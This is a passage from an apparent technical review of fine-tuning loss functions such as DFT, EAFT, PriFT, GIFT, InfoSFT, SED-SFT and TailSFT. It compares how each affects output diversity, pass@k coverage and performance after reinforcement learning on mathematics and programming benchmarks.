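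DFT and EAFT differ most where the model is uncertain. If 20 tokens each have a probability of 0.05, DFT gives the target a weight of 0.05, while EAFT gives it the full weight of 1. So EAFT can still teach the model which of several plausible steps to take.

Confident conflicts can also contain useful information. When Diao and colleagues dropped the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy, the average mathematics score was 65.6, compared with 69.3 for EAFT. That cutoff also removed tokens on which the model and the example agreed, but those have such small gradients that the lower score probably came mostly from removing the conflicts. EAFT can also preserve a model's confident mistakes, so it would be a poor choice for correcting an outdated fact. The experiments did not include RL, so they support the claim about forgetting but not the claim about preparing a model for RL.

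### Leaving out uncertain tokens

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking*, reach almost the opposite conclusion about uncertain tokens. Their method, EKSFT, removes the training example's influence at the 20% of positions with the highest entropy and the 20% where the model has moved farthest from its original distribution. These groups overlap and together cover about 27% of all tokens. At those positions, the loss rewards entropy and penalizes further movement away from the original model.

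They argue that uncertain positions produce the largest gradients, whereas Diao and colleagues say that gradients are smaller when a model is uncertain. The two claims use different comparisons. The squared length of the gradient on the logits is Σπ² + 1 − 2p, where Σπ² is the sum of the squared token probabilities and p is the target's probability. The length is about 1.4 when the target has a probability of 0.01 and one rival has 0.99, about 1.0 when the target is one of 100 equally likely tokens, and only 0.014 when the target has 0.99 and one rival has the rest. Any unlikely target therefore produces a large gradient, which is about 40% larger when the model is confident in another token than when it is uncertain.

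To test the effect on RL, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on 3,000 mathematics solutions for up to eight passes. They then trained every version on 43,000 other problems with DAPO, the variant of GRPO described earlier. The table shows average scores, in percent, on four competition tests before and after RL, including RL without SFT.

| Start | 4 billion: pass@1 | 4 billion: pass@32 | 8 billion: pass@1 | 8 billion: pass@32 |
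|---|---|---|---|---|
| No SFT | 29.7 → 43.4 | 55.8 → 66.2 | 31.2 → 46.6 | 60.6 → 70.1 |
| Standard SFT | 41.0 → 45.8 | 63.3 → 70.2 | 39.1 → 48.3 | 70.4 → 72.7 |
| DFT | 35.5 → 39.1 | 59.7 → 65.1 | 36.2 → 39.9 | 62.4 → 65.9 |
| PSFT (clipping) | 38.6 → 45.9 | 57.4 → 68.4 | 31.1 → 47.8 | 61.2 → 69.6 |
| EKSFT | 41.7 → 47.4 | 68.4 → 75.8 | 43.1 → 51.1 | 71.8 → 78.3 |

EKSFT scored highest on both measures with both models. Some of its lead comes from only a few problems, since three of the four tests have just 30 each. On the larger model, solving five more problems than standard SFT on the 2025 AIME accounts for about three-quarters of EKSFT's advantage in pass@32 after RL.

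Leaving out tokens doesn't explain the gain by itself either. When tokens were left out without adding the entropy reward and the penalty for movement, pass@32 before RL averaged 62.5% on the smaller model and 67.0% on the larger one, both below standard SFT. Applying those two terms to every token without leaving any out gave 63.6% and 66.2%. Only the combination clearly helped, and its results depended on the settings. When the share for each group rose from 20% to 40%, the smaller model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell from 45.7% to 35.0%.

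The same experiment provides some of the strongest evidence against DFT. On both models, DFT finished below standard SFT and even below the version that went straight to RL. This is compatible with the view that unlikely tokens do damage, because standard SFT can harm a model by pushing too hard on them while DFT harms it in another way. The methods differ in whether their weights change as the model trains, how they limit updates, which tokens they affect, and what kind of variety they preserve, and each difference needs its own test.

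### Weights from the current or the original model

DFT and EAFT both compute their loss weights from the model as it trains. This feedback reinforces itself in DFT, but in EAFT a position gets less weight as the model becomes more certain there, so learning slows down.

In the earlier example, token A continues a text 60% of the time and token B 40%. At each training step, EAFT gives both tokens the same weight because they share a position. This changes the speed of training but not the balance between the tokens, so their probabilities still tend toward 60% and 40%. DFT gives the likelier token more weight, so the probabilities do not tend toward that split. A weight computed from the current model therefore creates the harmful feedback only if it also favors one continuation over another at the same position.

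PriFT's results support this explanation, because freezing DFT's weights improved both accuracy and coverage after RL. EKSFT is less informative here, because it chooses some tokens by the current model's entropy and others by their distance from the original model.

A decisive experiment would train four versions of a model, with probability or entropy weights that are either frozen or computed online. Each version would then go through the same RL with several random seeds. If DFT's feedback causes the harm, freezing the weights should help the probability-weighted model much more than the entropy-weighted one.

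### A limit or a proportional weight

In Liu and colleagues' EKSFT study, the larger model's pass@1 was five points higher with DFT than with clipping before RL, but eight points lower afterward. On the smaller model, clipping led by three points before RL and by seven afterward. Clipping also restrains unlikely tokens, so the problem seems to lie in how DFT restrains them.

Neither pass@32 nor the size of the change in the model's parameters explains the difference. Before RL, DFT had a slightly higher pass@32 than clipping on both models. DFT and clipping both changed the parameters less than EKSFT or standard SFT did. Zhu and colleagues found a large shift in output probabilities after DFT. Both findings can be true, because small parameter changes can have large effects on a model's output, and the studies used different models and data.

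In these mathematics experiments, clipping was not clearly better than standard SFT at preparing models for RL. After RL, its pass@1 was 0.1 points higher on the smaller model and 0.5 points lower on the larger one, and its pass@32 was lower on both. The 7.09% gain reported in *Clipping Low-Probability Tokens in SFT Yields a Generalizable Initialization for RL* came from agent tasks, where keeping general skills may matter more.

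DFT also did poorly on tool use. Qwen3-4B scored 82.4% on live function-calling tasks before training on tool-use examples, 84.4% after training with standard SFT, and 70.5% after training with DFT. DFT did better than standard SFT at recognizing requests for which no tool was relevant. The test did not include RL, so it cannot show whether DFT would also have been the worse starting point for RL.

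DFT and clipping differ in both their feedback and the strength of their restraint. To separate these effects, researchers could compare clipping, online DFT and DFT with frozen weights on the same agent and mathematics examples. They would need to set the learning rates so that all three methods moved the output distribution equally far from its starting point. Otherwise, one method might do better only because it changed the model less.

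### Noise or new knowledge

Discarding an unlikely token is harmless if the token is a quirk of wording, but not if it begins a method the model needs to learn. *Don't Force the Fit* (2026) supports the first interpretation, reporting that unlikely tokens in reasoning examples often reflect style or one particular way of writing a solution. Liu and colleagues' ProFit study likewise labeled most unlikely tokens as interchangeable wording.

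Clipping affects words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which can introduce a correction or a different approach even though they may look like matters of style. This suggests that whether an unlikely word is noise depends on what the model writes after it, and cannot be judged from the word's probability or dictionary meaning.

Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2025) give evidence in *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* that SFT can teach new solutions. They compared released models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters before and after different kinds of training, sampling 256 responses to each competition problem. They grouped responses that shared many character sequences and counted the groups separately for correct and incorrect answers. SFT on a strong model's reasoning increased the number of distinct correct solutions without removing the incorrect ones, while RL reduced the number of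 both.

They also split the responses into sentences and sorted these into 2,000 groups by meaning. RL concentrated much of the reasoning in a few groups, while SFT spread it over many more. After RL, frequency dropped about 2.5 times as steeply from common groups to rare ones as it had before training. After SFT, it dropped only about a third as steeply as before training.

This result seems to conflict with Karouzos and colleagues' finding that diversity fell after SFT on reasoning traces. But they compared the meaning of answers across varied tasks, whereas Matsutani and colleagues counted differently worded solutions to competition problems. A model that learns to reason at length could find more ways to solve mathematics problems while its answers to other prompts become more alike. The released models also differed in training data and methods, so comparing them can't isolate the effect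 of the SFT loss.

None of these models was trained with confidence weighting, which would have given little weight to any steps in the teacher's solutions that were very unlikely under the student model.

RL may not make up for the omission. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) examined positions where RL had substantially changed a model's next-token distribution. After DAPO, only about 5% of the top-ranked tokens at these positions had a probability below 1% in the base model. The share was close to zero with SimpleRL, another RL recipe, because DAPO allows larger increases in the probability of rare tokens. Such changes may still matter when they happen, but a token that SFT leaves below 1% is unlikely to become the model's first choice.

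An experiment could include both kinds of unlikely token in the same training examples. Some would be unusual connecting words, and others would begin a method the model rarely uses but certain test problems require. Both would start with the same probability. Researchers would fine-tune separate models with standard SFT, clipping and DFT, apply identical RL to each, and count how often each model used that method correctly. If unlikely tokens are mostly harmful noise, limiting their influence on training should improve accuracy without reducing use of the method.

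### Useful variety or mere randomness

Even if confidence weighting lowers entropy, the drop might not matter for RL. In *Diversity or Precision?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that models with more peaked distributions often learned more from RL. They changed the loss function during pretraining on 500 billion tokens and during a later stage on 100 billion more. They then trained three models with GRPO for 1,000 steps on mathematics problems.

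Their loss multiplies the standard loss by p^(1 − (1 − p)^β), where p is the target token's probability. Setting β = 0 gives standard training. A β of −0.25 lowered entropy during pretraining, and a β of 0.5 raised it. Each cell in the table gives Avg@128 and then Pass@64 after RL, both averaged over six tests.

| Model | β = −0.25 (more peaked) | β = 0 (standard) | β = 0.5 (flatter) |
|---|---|---|---|
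| 4 billion parameters | 21.3 / 50.4 | 20.5 / 51.0 | 21.4 / 50.1 |
| 10 billion, 0.5 billion active per token | 16.2 / 50.8 | 14.4 / 47.5 | 14.5 / 49.6 |
| 20 billion, 1 billion active per token | 36.1 / 67.5 | 34.8 / 65.6 | 32.4 / 68.0 |

The more peaked setting beat standard training in average accuracy on all three models. It did not consistently beat the flatter setting, contrary to what Wu and colleagues report. The two had the same accuracy on the smallest model, and the flatter setting had a slightly higher Pass@64 on the largest.

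In models trained with the flatter setting, entropy collapsed early in RL and responses became much shorter. High entropy at the start did not ensure continued exploration, which counts against treating it as good preparation for RL.

It is much weaker evidence about DFT, because it changed the weights far less than DFT does. With β = −0.25, a target token with probability 0.5 has a weight of 1.14 and one with probability 0.01 has a weight of 1.01, a difference of about 13%. DFT gives the first token 50 times the weight of the second. The formula approaches DFT only as β grows without limit. At β = 0.5, the weights are 0.82 and 0.98, so the likelier token gets the smaller weight, which is the opposite of DFT. Pretraining also exposes a model to many continuations of similar text, whereas an SFT dataset may contain only one solution per problem.

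Another setting in the same study penalized every token outside the model's 100 most likely choices. After RL, the largest model reached an Avg@128 of 36.0 and a Pass@64 of 67.6, almost the same as with the more peaked setting. This suggests that RL doesn't need the randomness that comes from very unlikely tokens, and that removing them can help if plausible alternatives remain.

*Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) makes a similar distinction during RL. Its method filters out tokens below a probability threshold and protects the remaining unlikely ones. In one example, the filter kept words that guided the reasoning, such as "wait" and "then", and removed less relevant ones, such as "also" and "that".

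EKSFT's results also suggest that it matters where entropy is added. When Liu and colleagues applied the method's entropy reward and movement penalty to a random 10% of tokens, the smaller model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME was 35.0%, compared with 45.7% when they used EKSFT's own token selection. Random selection would often encourage variation where only one symbol is correct.

Useful variety may still help later RL. *Getting Your LLMs Ready for Reinforcement Learning with Lightweight SFT* (2026) found that the most diverse SFT checkpoints consistently gave the best results after RL. Stopping SFT at peak diversity also worked better than choosing the checkpoint by its performance. But checkpoints from different points in training also differ in other ways, such as how far they have moved from the original model.

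A better test would hold token entropy constant and vary the number of solution methods. One dataset would present a single method in many wordings, and another would present several methods in similar wording. Researchers would adjust the examples until the two fine-tuned models had equal entropy and pass@1, then train both with identical RL. If RL benefits from having several methods, the model trained on them should score higher after RL, especially on problems where the most common method fails.

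## Training methods that limit the narrowing

Several methods try to keep the benefits of SFT without narrowing the model's outputs before RL. Some keep the loss weights from changing with the model during training, some soften the training target, some preserve entropy at selected token positions, and one skips examples the model has already learned. Not every method's evaluation included RL after SFT.

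### One token under different losses

The original model in the earlier example continues "So long and thanks for" with "all" (0.44), "the" (0.33), "your" (0.15) or "that" (0.08). Suppose the training example continues with "your". The table shows the push on the logit of "your" at its starting probability of 0.15, after training on other examples has lowered that probability to 0.03, and after training has raised it to 0.60. PriFT is the frozen-weight method of Wang and colleagues, and GIFT is the softened target of Zhao and colleagues.

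| Loss | At 0.15 (start) | At 0.03 | At 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| DFT | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| PriFT, original probability as weight | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| PriFT, frozen cutoff | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GIFT, β = 2 | 0.42 | 0.54 | −0.03 |
| GIFT, β = 10 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.40 |

DFT and the frozen weight initially push the probability of "your" up by the same amount. If training elsewhere suppresses the word, DFT's push falls to less than a quarter of its initial value, leaving little to reverse the drop, while the frozen weight's push grows slightly. GIFT with β = 2 has a target probability of 0.57 and pushes the word's probability down once it exceeds that level. With β = 10, the smaller of the two values Zhao and colleagues used in their main experiments, GIFT is almost identical to standard SFT at this position.

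### Weights from the unchanged model

Wang and colleagues proposed two frozen rules. PriFT-prob is a version of DFT that weights each target token by its probability under the original model. PriFT-mass, the frozen cutoff described earlier, keeps a target token only if that token and all tokens no more likely than it together have at least half of the original model's probability. In the example, this total is 0.56 for "the", which is kept, and 0.23 for "your", which is dropped.

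The model's most probable token always passes the cutoff, even if its probability is only 0.05. PriFT-mass therefore doesn't favor easy positions, where one token has nearly all the probability, over harder ones. But if one token has more than half the probability, the cutoff discards every alternative. In the earlier example, where the data continue with A 60% of the time and the model initially gives A a 10% probability, PriFT-mass would train only on B and push A toward zero, whereas PriFT-prob would raise A to 14%.

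Both rules require running the original model over the dataset once, which adds about a third to the computation for one training pass, or a sixth for two. The program stores one number per token, so it doesn't have to keep a second model in memory.

Freezing also helped other weighting rules. The table shows Pass@16 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B before RL, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Rule | Online weights | Frozen weights | Change |
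|---|---|---|---|
| DFT | 54.23 | 63.71 | +9.48 |
| IDFT | 54.51 | 60.10 | +5.59 |
| TALR | 57.41 | 62.00 | +4.59 |
| EAFT | 50.22 | 51.02 | +0.80 |

EAFT, the only rule in the table that doesn't favor likely tokens, gained little from freezing, as expected if feedback causes the harm.

A medical experiment fits this explanation less well. Wang and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B on 10,000 questions, using only half of the tokens. Freezing the selection raised accuracy from 31.04% to 33.91% when they kept the positions with the highest entropy, and from 27.32% to 30.59% when they kept the most likely tokens. Because the gains were similar, frozen statistics seem to have some advantage besides breaking DFT's loop. Training on the least likely half of the tokens, chosen with frozen probabilities, gave 35.68%, better than both the most likely half and standard SFT (33.37%). Much of what the model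 needed to learn about medicine was apparently in the less likely tokens.

The choice of reference model matters too. The lightly fine-tuned references described earlier gave worse weights than the original model. Wang and colleagues also tried using a slowly moving average of the model in training as the reference. Slower averages generally gave a higher Pass@16, but none beat the original model.

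Using a stronger reference model helped in one case and hurt in another. Weights from a mathematics model raised the Pass@16 of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B from 46.13 to 47.33, but weights from the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model lowered the Pass@16 of its 1.5-billion-parameter version from 63.71 to 59.93.

PriFT-prob raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average programming score from 51.83% to 55.25%, while standard SFT and DFT lowered it to 43.86% and 42.19%. Only PriFT-mass improved Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's score, by 0.3 points. Wang and colleagues ran RL only on the mathematics models. After RL, models trained with either frozen rule had higher single-attempt accuracy than those trained with DFT or standard SFT.

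### A penalty for leaving the original model

Anchored SFT, the method of Zhu and colleagues, keeps DFT's online weights but adds a penalty for drift. Its loss for each token is

−sg(p) log p + β·KL(original model ‖ current model)

The penalty grows when the current model gives low probability to tokens that were plausible under the original model. It pulls each token's logit with a strength of β times the difference between the token's original and current probabilities.

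In the two-token example, DFT alone drives A's probability toward 1. With β = 0.05, the value Wang and colleagues used, the two forces balance when A's probability is 0.78. B's probability is then 22%, well below its 40% share of the data but high enough for B to appear often.

Results measured before RL match this calculation. Wang and colleagues report that the penalty raised DFT's Pass@16 from 53.86 to 60.85 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and from 57.41 to 62.33 on Qwen3-8B-Base. Single-attempt accuracy changed little on the first model and fell by 1.4 points on the second. On 100,000 medical questions, Anchored SFT averaged 42.40%, compared with 42.03% for PriFT-mass and 33.52% for standard SFT.

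Computing the penalty requires the original model's full next-token distribution at every position. Storing these distributions would take far more space than storing PriFT's single numbers, so the original model normally runs alongside the one being trained.

Anchored SFT did less well after RL. In the GIFT study, it finished below standard SFT on both models tested.

### A softer target

GIFT trains toward the finite-β target derived earlier instead of a one-hot target. Like Anchored SFT, it needs the original model's full distribution.

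Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned two models for six epochs on 10,000 mathematics problems with solutions from DeepSeek-R1. They then ran GRPO on 10,000 other problems, with eight rollouts per problem. The table shows accuracy after RL, in percent, averaged over four mathematics and two programming tests.

| Start | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No SFT | 53.92 | 26.26 |
| Standard SFT | 55.06 | 34.12 |
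| Standard SFT with an entropy reward | 56.08 | 34.31 |
| Label smoothing | 53.01 | 30.83 |
| Distillation from the original model | 55.45 | 34.19 |
| DFT | 50.91 | 31.33 |
| Anchored SFT | 53.59 | 29.19 |
| PSFT (clipping) | 56.33 | 35.47 |
| GIFT | 59.55 | 39.07 |

GIFT finished 4.5 and 5.0 points above standard SFT, and 4.3 and 8.3 points above it on four tests outside mathematics and programming. DFT finished below standard SFT on both models and, on Qwen, also below the model trained with RL alone.

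It is less clear that GIFT did better because it preserved variety. Before RL, Qwen trained with GIFT scored 5.2 points higher in pass@8 on four mathematics tests than Qwen trained with standard SFT. Six AIME problems account for almost all of that lead, and the gaps on the two larger tests were under half a point. On Llama, the pass@8 lead was only 0.6 points, yet the gain after RL was slightly larger than on Qwen.

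The size of β raises another doubt. With β = 20, the value used for Qwen, the target leaves more than 1% of the probability for other tokens only if the original model gave the example's token a probability below about 1 in 5 million. With β = 10, the value used for Llama, the threshold is about 1 in 220, so the softening affects many more tokens.

At ordinary positions, the distillation baseline leaves more probability for alternative tokens than GIFT does. Its target gives 99% weight to the example and 1% to the original model's distribution. For "your", this leaves other words a combined probability of 0.85%, compared with 0.03% under GIFT with β = 10. Yet distillation hardly improved on standard SFT. GIFT's target is softer than the distillation target only where the original model gives the example's token almost no probability, so GIFT's benefit may come from weakening updates on those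 tokens, as one would expect under the rival view in the previous section.

Zhao and colleagues chose β by running a small set of trials and comparing accuracy on mathematics benchmarks after RL. Accuracy peaked with β near 10 for Llama and near 20 for Qwen. They also tuned distillation and label smoothing but used the recommended settings for DFT, Anchored SFT and clipping, which may have put those methods at a disadvantage.

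### Favoring tokens of medium confidence

InfoSFT changes the weight instead of the target. In the analysis by Sabbaghi and colleagues described earlier, the best update moves the model's probability q for a response to the expert's probability. Since the expert's probability is unknown, they replace it with a constant, c, and apply the rule to each token. The weight is

q · max(0, logit(c) − logit(q)), where logit(x) = log(x / (1 − x))

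They set c to 0.93, close to the models' average token probability on their own correct responses. The weight is 0.07 for a token with probability 0.01 and 0.65 for one with probability 0.15. It peaks at 1.31 near a probability of 0.57, falls to 0.35 at 0.9, and is zero at 0.93 and above. The method takes a one-line code change and needs no second model.

InfoSFT computes its weights online, but in the two-token example it largely avoids DFT's collapse. Let z be the log-odds of A, log(p/(1 − p)), and let C be logit(0.93), which is 2.59. The average updates balance when 0.6(C − z) = 0.4(C + z), so z = 0.2C = 0.52 and A's probability is 0.63, close to its 60% share of the data. As A becomes more likely, its factor C − z shrinks and B's factor C + z grows, which counteracts the factor q. So online weights that partly favor likely tokens don't always cause collapse.

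Sabbaghi and colleagues trained three models on 100,000 NuminaMath solutions. The table shows pass@8 on 83 problems from the AMC, an American mathematics competition, averaged over three seeds.

| Model | Before training | Standard SFT | DFT | InfoSFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 63.4 | 54.4 | 56.4 | 67.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 68.0 | 62.1 | 58.9 | 69.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.8 | 31.7 | 15.2 | 35.2 |

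InfoSFT also kept entropy well above DFT's, which fell almost to zero. These experiments stopped before RL, so they show better coverage but don't show whether the final model would be better.

They also help explain DFT's high single-attempt scores. With greedy decoding on MATH problems, standard SFT beat DFT on the smaller Qwen model (61.6% to 59.2%) and on Llama (24.0% to 15.5%), but DFT still led by 12 points on the larger Qwen model. On the smaller Qwen model, at least, DFT's usual lead seems to come from having less of the sampling randomness that causes errors.

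InfoSFT did worse than standard SFT when the training examples used an unfamiliar format. Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on DeepSeek-R1 responses that put the reasoning between special markers. The model initially gave those markers very low probabilities, and it didn't learn to use them with either InfoSFT or DFT. After two passes of standard SFT, pass@8 on the AMC problems was 80.7%, compared with at best 73.5% for InfoSFT and 62.7% for DFT. PriFT-prob could have a similar problem, since a marker that starts with a probability of 0.001 keeps a weight of 0.001 throughout training.

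### Protecting entropy at selected positions

Other methods add a reward for variety to the loss. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) introduced an early example, GEM. It combines an entropy reward with reverse KL divergence, which is averaged over the model's own outputs instead of the training examples. GEM encourages variety at every position, including those where only one token makes sense.

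*SED-SFT* applies a similar idea at only some token positions. It adds (p − ½)², where p is the target token's probability, to the standard loss at the 30% of positions where the model's two most likely tokens have the lowest combined probability. This adds negligible computation.

The combined loss still pushes p toward 1, although the added term alone would push it toward one half. The push on the target's logit is (1 − p)²(1 + 2p). At p = 0.9 this is 0.028, compared with 0.1 for the standard loss, and at p = 0.15 it is 0.94, compared with 0.85. The method therefore raises the probability of unlikely tokens slightly faster than the standard loss does, then slows sharply as p approaches 1.

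*SED-SFT* tests the method by fine-tuning on 20,000 examples and then doing identical GRPO runs on 2,069 mathematics problems. The scores are average accuracies on eight mathematics benchmarks, before and after RL.

| Loss | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 43.33 → 56.00 | 22.25 → 35.65 |
| DFT | 54.24 → 55.36 | 25.43 → 30.95 |
| GEM | 40.89 → 55.46 | 20.58 → 32.66 |
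| SED-SFT at every position | 42.24 → 56.60 | 21.48 → 35.10 |
| SED-SFT at selected positions | 42.29 → 57.20 | 22.04 → 37.71 |

DFT scored higher than standard SFT before RL on both models, but lower afterward. On Qwen, the final gap was only 0.6 points, and DFT may have gained little because it was already close to the level that all the methods reached. That can't explain the result on Llama, where DFT led by 3.2 points before RL and trailed by 4.7 afterward. DFT's responses on Llama were also the most alike, with a Self-BLEU (a measure of how much wording a model's responses share) of 51.3, compared with 43.1 for standard SFT.

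More varied responses do not always lead to a better score after RL. On Llama, GEM's responses were more varied than those of standard SFT, with a Self-BLEU of 38.5 (lower means more varied), but its score after RL was three points lower. SED-SFT had the most varied responses, at 35.6, and the best final score. GEM and SED-SFT also differ in other ways, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of where they add variety. However, adding variety only at selected positions raised SED-SFT's final score by 0.6 points on Qwen and 2.6 on Llama.

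The gain required careful tuning. On Llama, applying the term at 50% or 20% of positions instead of 30% lowered the final score to about 35.7, level with standard SFT. Applying it at 80% lowered the score to 34.18, and selecting positions by the single most likely token lowered it to 34.68.

*Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* presents CurioSFT, which preserves entropy through self-distillation by using the model's own distribution as part of the training target. As mentioned earlier, a uniform entropy reward failed in the same work, and this agrees with the result for GEM.

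### Training on what the model has yet to learn

DFT gives a token more weight as the model learns it. In *TailSFT*, Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues (2026) do the reverse by leaving out examples on which the model has already improved. Before fine-tuning, they record the original model's average loss per token on every example. In each training batch of 8 or 16 examples, they compare the current loss with this starting value, drop a chosen fraction of the examples, those whose loss has fallen most, and apply the standard loss to the rest.

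The filter removes whole examples based on how much their loss has fallen since the start of training, rather than how probable they are. An example that was likely from the start stays in training if its loss has barely fallen, and unlikely tokens in retained examples still contribute their full SFT gradient. The only extra computation is the initial scoring pass and the current losses of examples that are then excluded from the update.

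Malladi and colleagues first tested filtering on a small model that finds paths through artificial graphs. Each graph had eight valid paths. Pretraining examples used all eight equally often, while fine-tuning examples used one path chosen by a hidden rule. Standard SFT had the best pass@1, but filtering gave a much higher pass@8. TailSFT did slightly worse here than two simpler filters that didn't use the original model. All graphs had the same starting difficulty, so comparing each example with its starting loss added only noise.

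#### The theory

Their theory measures coverage at scale N by the share of the expert's output made up of responses that the expert gives at least N times as often as the model does. A smaller share means better coverage. For example, a response that the expert gives 16% of the time and the model less than 1% is poorly covered at N = 16. N corresponds roughly to the number of attempts needed to find a good response.

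The theory assumes that the expert is the original model with all wrong responses removed. The original model's relative probabilities of correct responses are then exactly right, but a small dataset reproduces them imperfectly. A response that should appear twice may appear only once, and standard SFT then gives it half the correct probability.

TailSFT's idealized rule stops training on a response once its probability reaches a chosen multiple of its original value. Malladi and colleagues prove that, with the best multiple, this rule gives coverage at least as good as standard SFT or any fixed probability threshold.

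The guarantee is weak when the original model's total probability of a correct response is at least 1/N, because the proof then uses a factor of 1, which leaves the model unchanged. At N = 16, the theorem therefore supports training only on problems that the model solves in fewer than 1 in 16 attempts. The assumption about the expert also excludes the common use of SFT to teach a method that the original model wrongly ranks low.

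#### Results before and after RL

Malladi and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-3 7B on one mathematics dataset and three programming datasets, and made 18 comparisons between TailSFT and standard SFT. TailSFT raised pass@16 in 15 of them. It raised pass@1 in nine and lowered it in the other nine.

The largest gain was on CruxEval-O, a test of predicting a program's output, where pass@16 rose from 24.2% to 41.0%. But pass@1 also rose, from 4.2% to 13.2%, so much of the gain probably came from better accuracy rather than more variety. The results on MBPP+, a set of short Python problems, are more informative about variety because pass@16 rose while pass@1 fell.

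They then applied GRPO with identical settings to each pair of models. Each cell shows the standard SFT score, then the TailSFT score.

| Fine-tuning data and test | Pass@1 before RL | Pass@16 before RL | Pass@1 after RL | Pass@16 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMathInstruct-2, hardest MATH problems | 24.80 / 25.16 | 66.42 / 69.15 | 57.70 / 60.26 | 83.83 / 87.06 |
| OpenMathInstruct-2, AIME | 3.65 / 4.03 | 15.24 / 18.31 | 14.40 / 15.61 | 32.76 / 36.06 |
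| BigCode, MBPP+ | 53.04 / 51.36 | 74.69 / 78.84 | 69.57 / 73.50 | 75.93 / 78.66 |
| Magicoder, MBPP+ | 55.35 / 54.60 | 75.31 / 78.66 | 70.52 / 73.24 | 78.22 / 80.60 |
| OpenCodeInstruct, MBPP+ | 58.26 / 55.81 | 81.22 / 82.36 | 74.67 / 76.30 | 84.22 / 84.04 |

In all three programming comparisons, TailSFT started RL with lower single-attempt accuracy and finished with higher accuracy. Its lead in pass@16 before RL and its final lead in accuracy were both largest with BigCode and smallest with OpenCodeInstruct. This is good evidence that coverage before RL can matter more than initial accuracy.

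This is only indirect evidence against confidence weighting, because Malladi and colleagues did not test DFT, and their filter differs from it in several ways. They also used only four rollouts per problem. Rare solutions are especially easy to miss in such small groups, so a larger group might have reduced TailSFT's advantage.

#### Predicting when the filter helps

The researchers also offer a coverage ratio for deciding when to use TailSFT. Calculating it requires only the original model and one standard SFT run. They take the problems on which the original model's pass@16 is between 5% and 95%, convert each model's pass@1 into an expected pass@16, and divide the total drop caused by SFT by the total gain.

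Suppose SFT raises the success rate on one problem from 10% to 20% and lowers it on another from 10% to 5%. Average accuracy rises, but expected pass@16 increases by 0.16 on the first problem and falls by 0.25 on the second, so SFT has lost about 1.6 times as much coverage as it has gained.

The ratio was above 1 in 11 of the 18 comparisons. On the same problems, TailSFT improved pass@16 in ten of these and left it essentially unchanged in the other. It also improved pass@16 in several comparisons with a ratio below 1, so a low ratio is not a reason to rule the method out.

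### Stopping earlier or repairing the model afterward

Stopping SFT early is the simplest remedy and saves computing time. *Getting Your LLMs Ready for Reinforcement Learning with Lightweight SFT* found that the most diverse checkpoints did best after RL, and it proposes a method called AESL for keeping SFT light. But if training stops too soon, the model may not have learned what the examples were meant to teach. In the experiment with unfamiliar reasoning markers, a second pass of standard SFT raised pass@8 from 75.9% to 80.7% on the AMC problems and from 40.0% to 43.3% on AIME. Early stopping also worked poorly in Qu and colleagues' experiments.

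Switching to a different loss after one pass of standard SFT can work better than a second pass of standard SFT. Sabbaghi and colleagues used the first pass to teach the format, then trained for one pass with InfoSFT. Pass@8 on AIME reached 50.0%, two problems more than after two passes of standard SFT, but pass@8 on the AMC problems was four points lower. When the second pass used DFT instead, pass@8 fell to 30.0% on AIME and 59.0% on the AMC problems, well below the scores after the first pass. They did not train any of these models further with RL.

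Generic regularization has worked poorly. In Aphale and Liu's experiments, label smoothing did not rescue the model with the longest SFT. Zhao and colleagues found that as the share of probability spread over the vocabulary rose from 1% to 10%, average accuracy after RL fell steadily, from 53.0% to 46.6% on Qwen and from 30.8% to 23.5% on Llama. Even at 1%, a model that matched the smoothed targets exactly would pick a random token about five times in a 500-token solution.

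A KL penalty during RL also failed to fix the problem in Aphale and Liu's models. Such a penalty usually keeps the policy close to the fine-tuned checkpoint. Anchored SFT instead applies a KL penalty during fine-tuning and measures distance from the original model, which can still produce alternative outputs.
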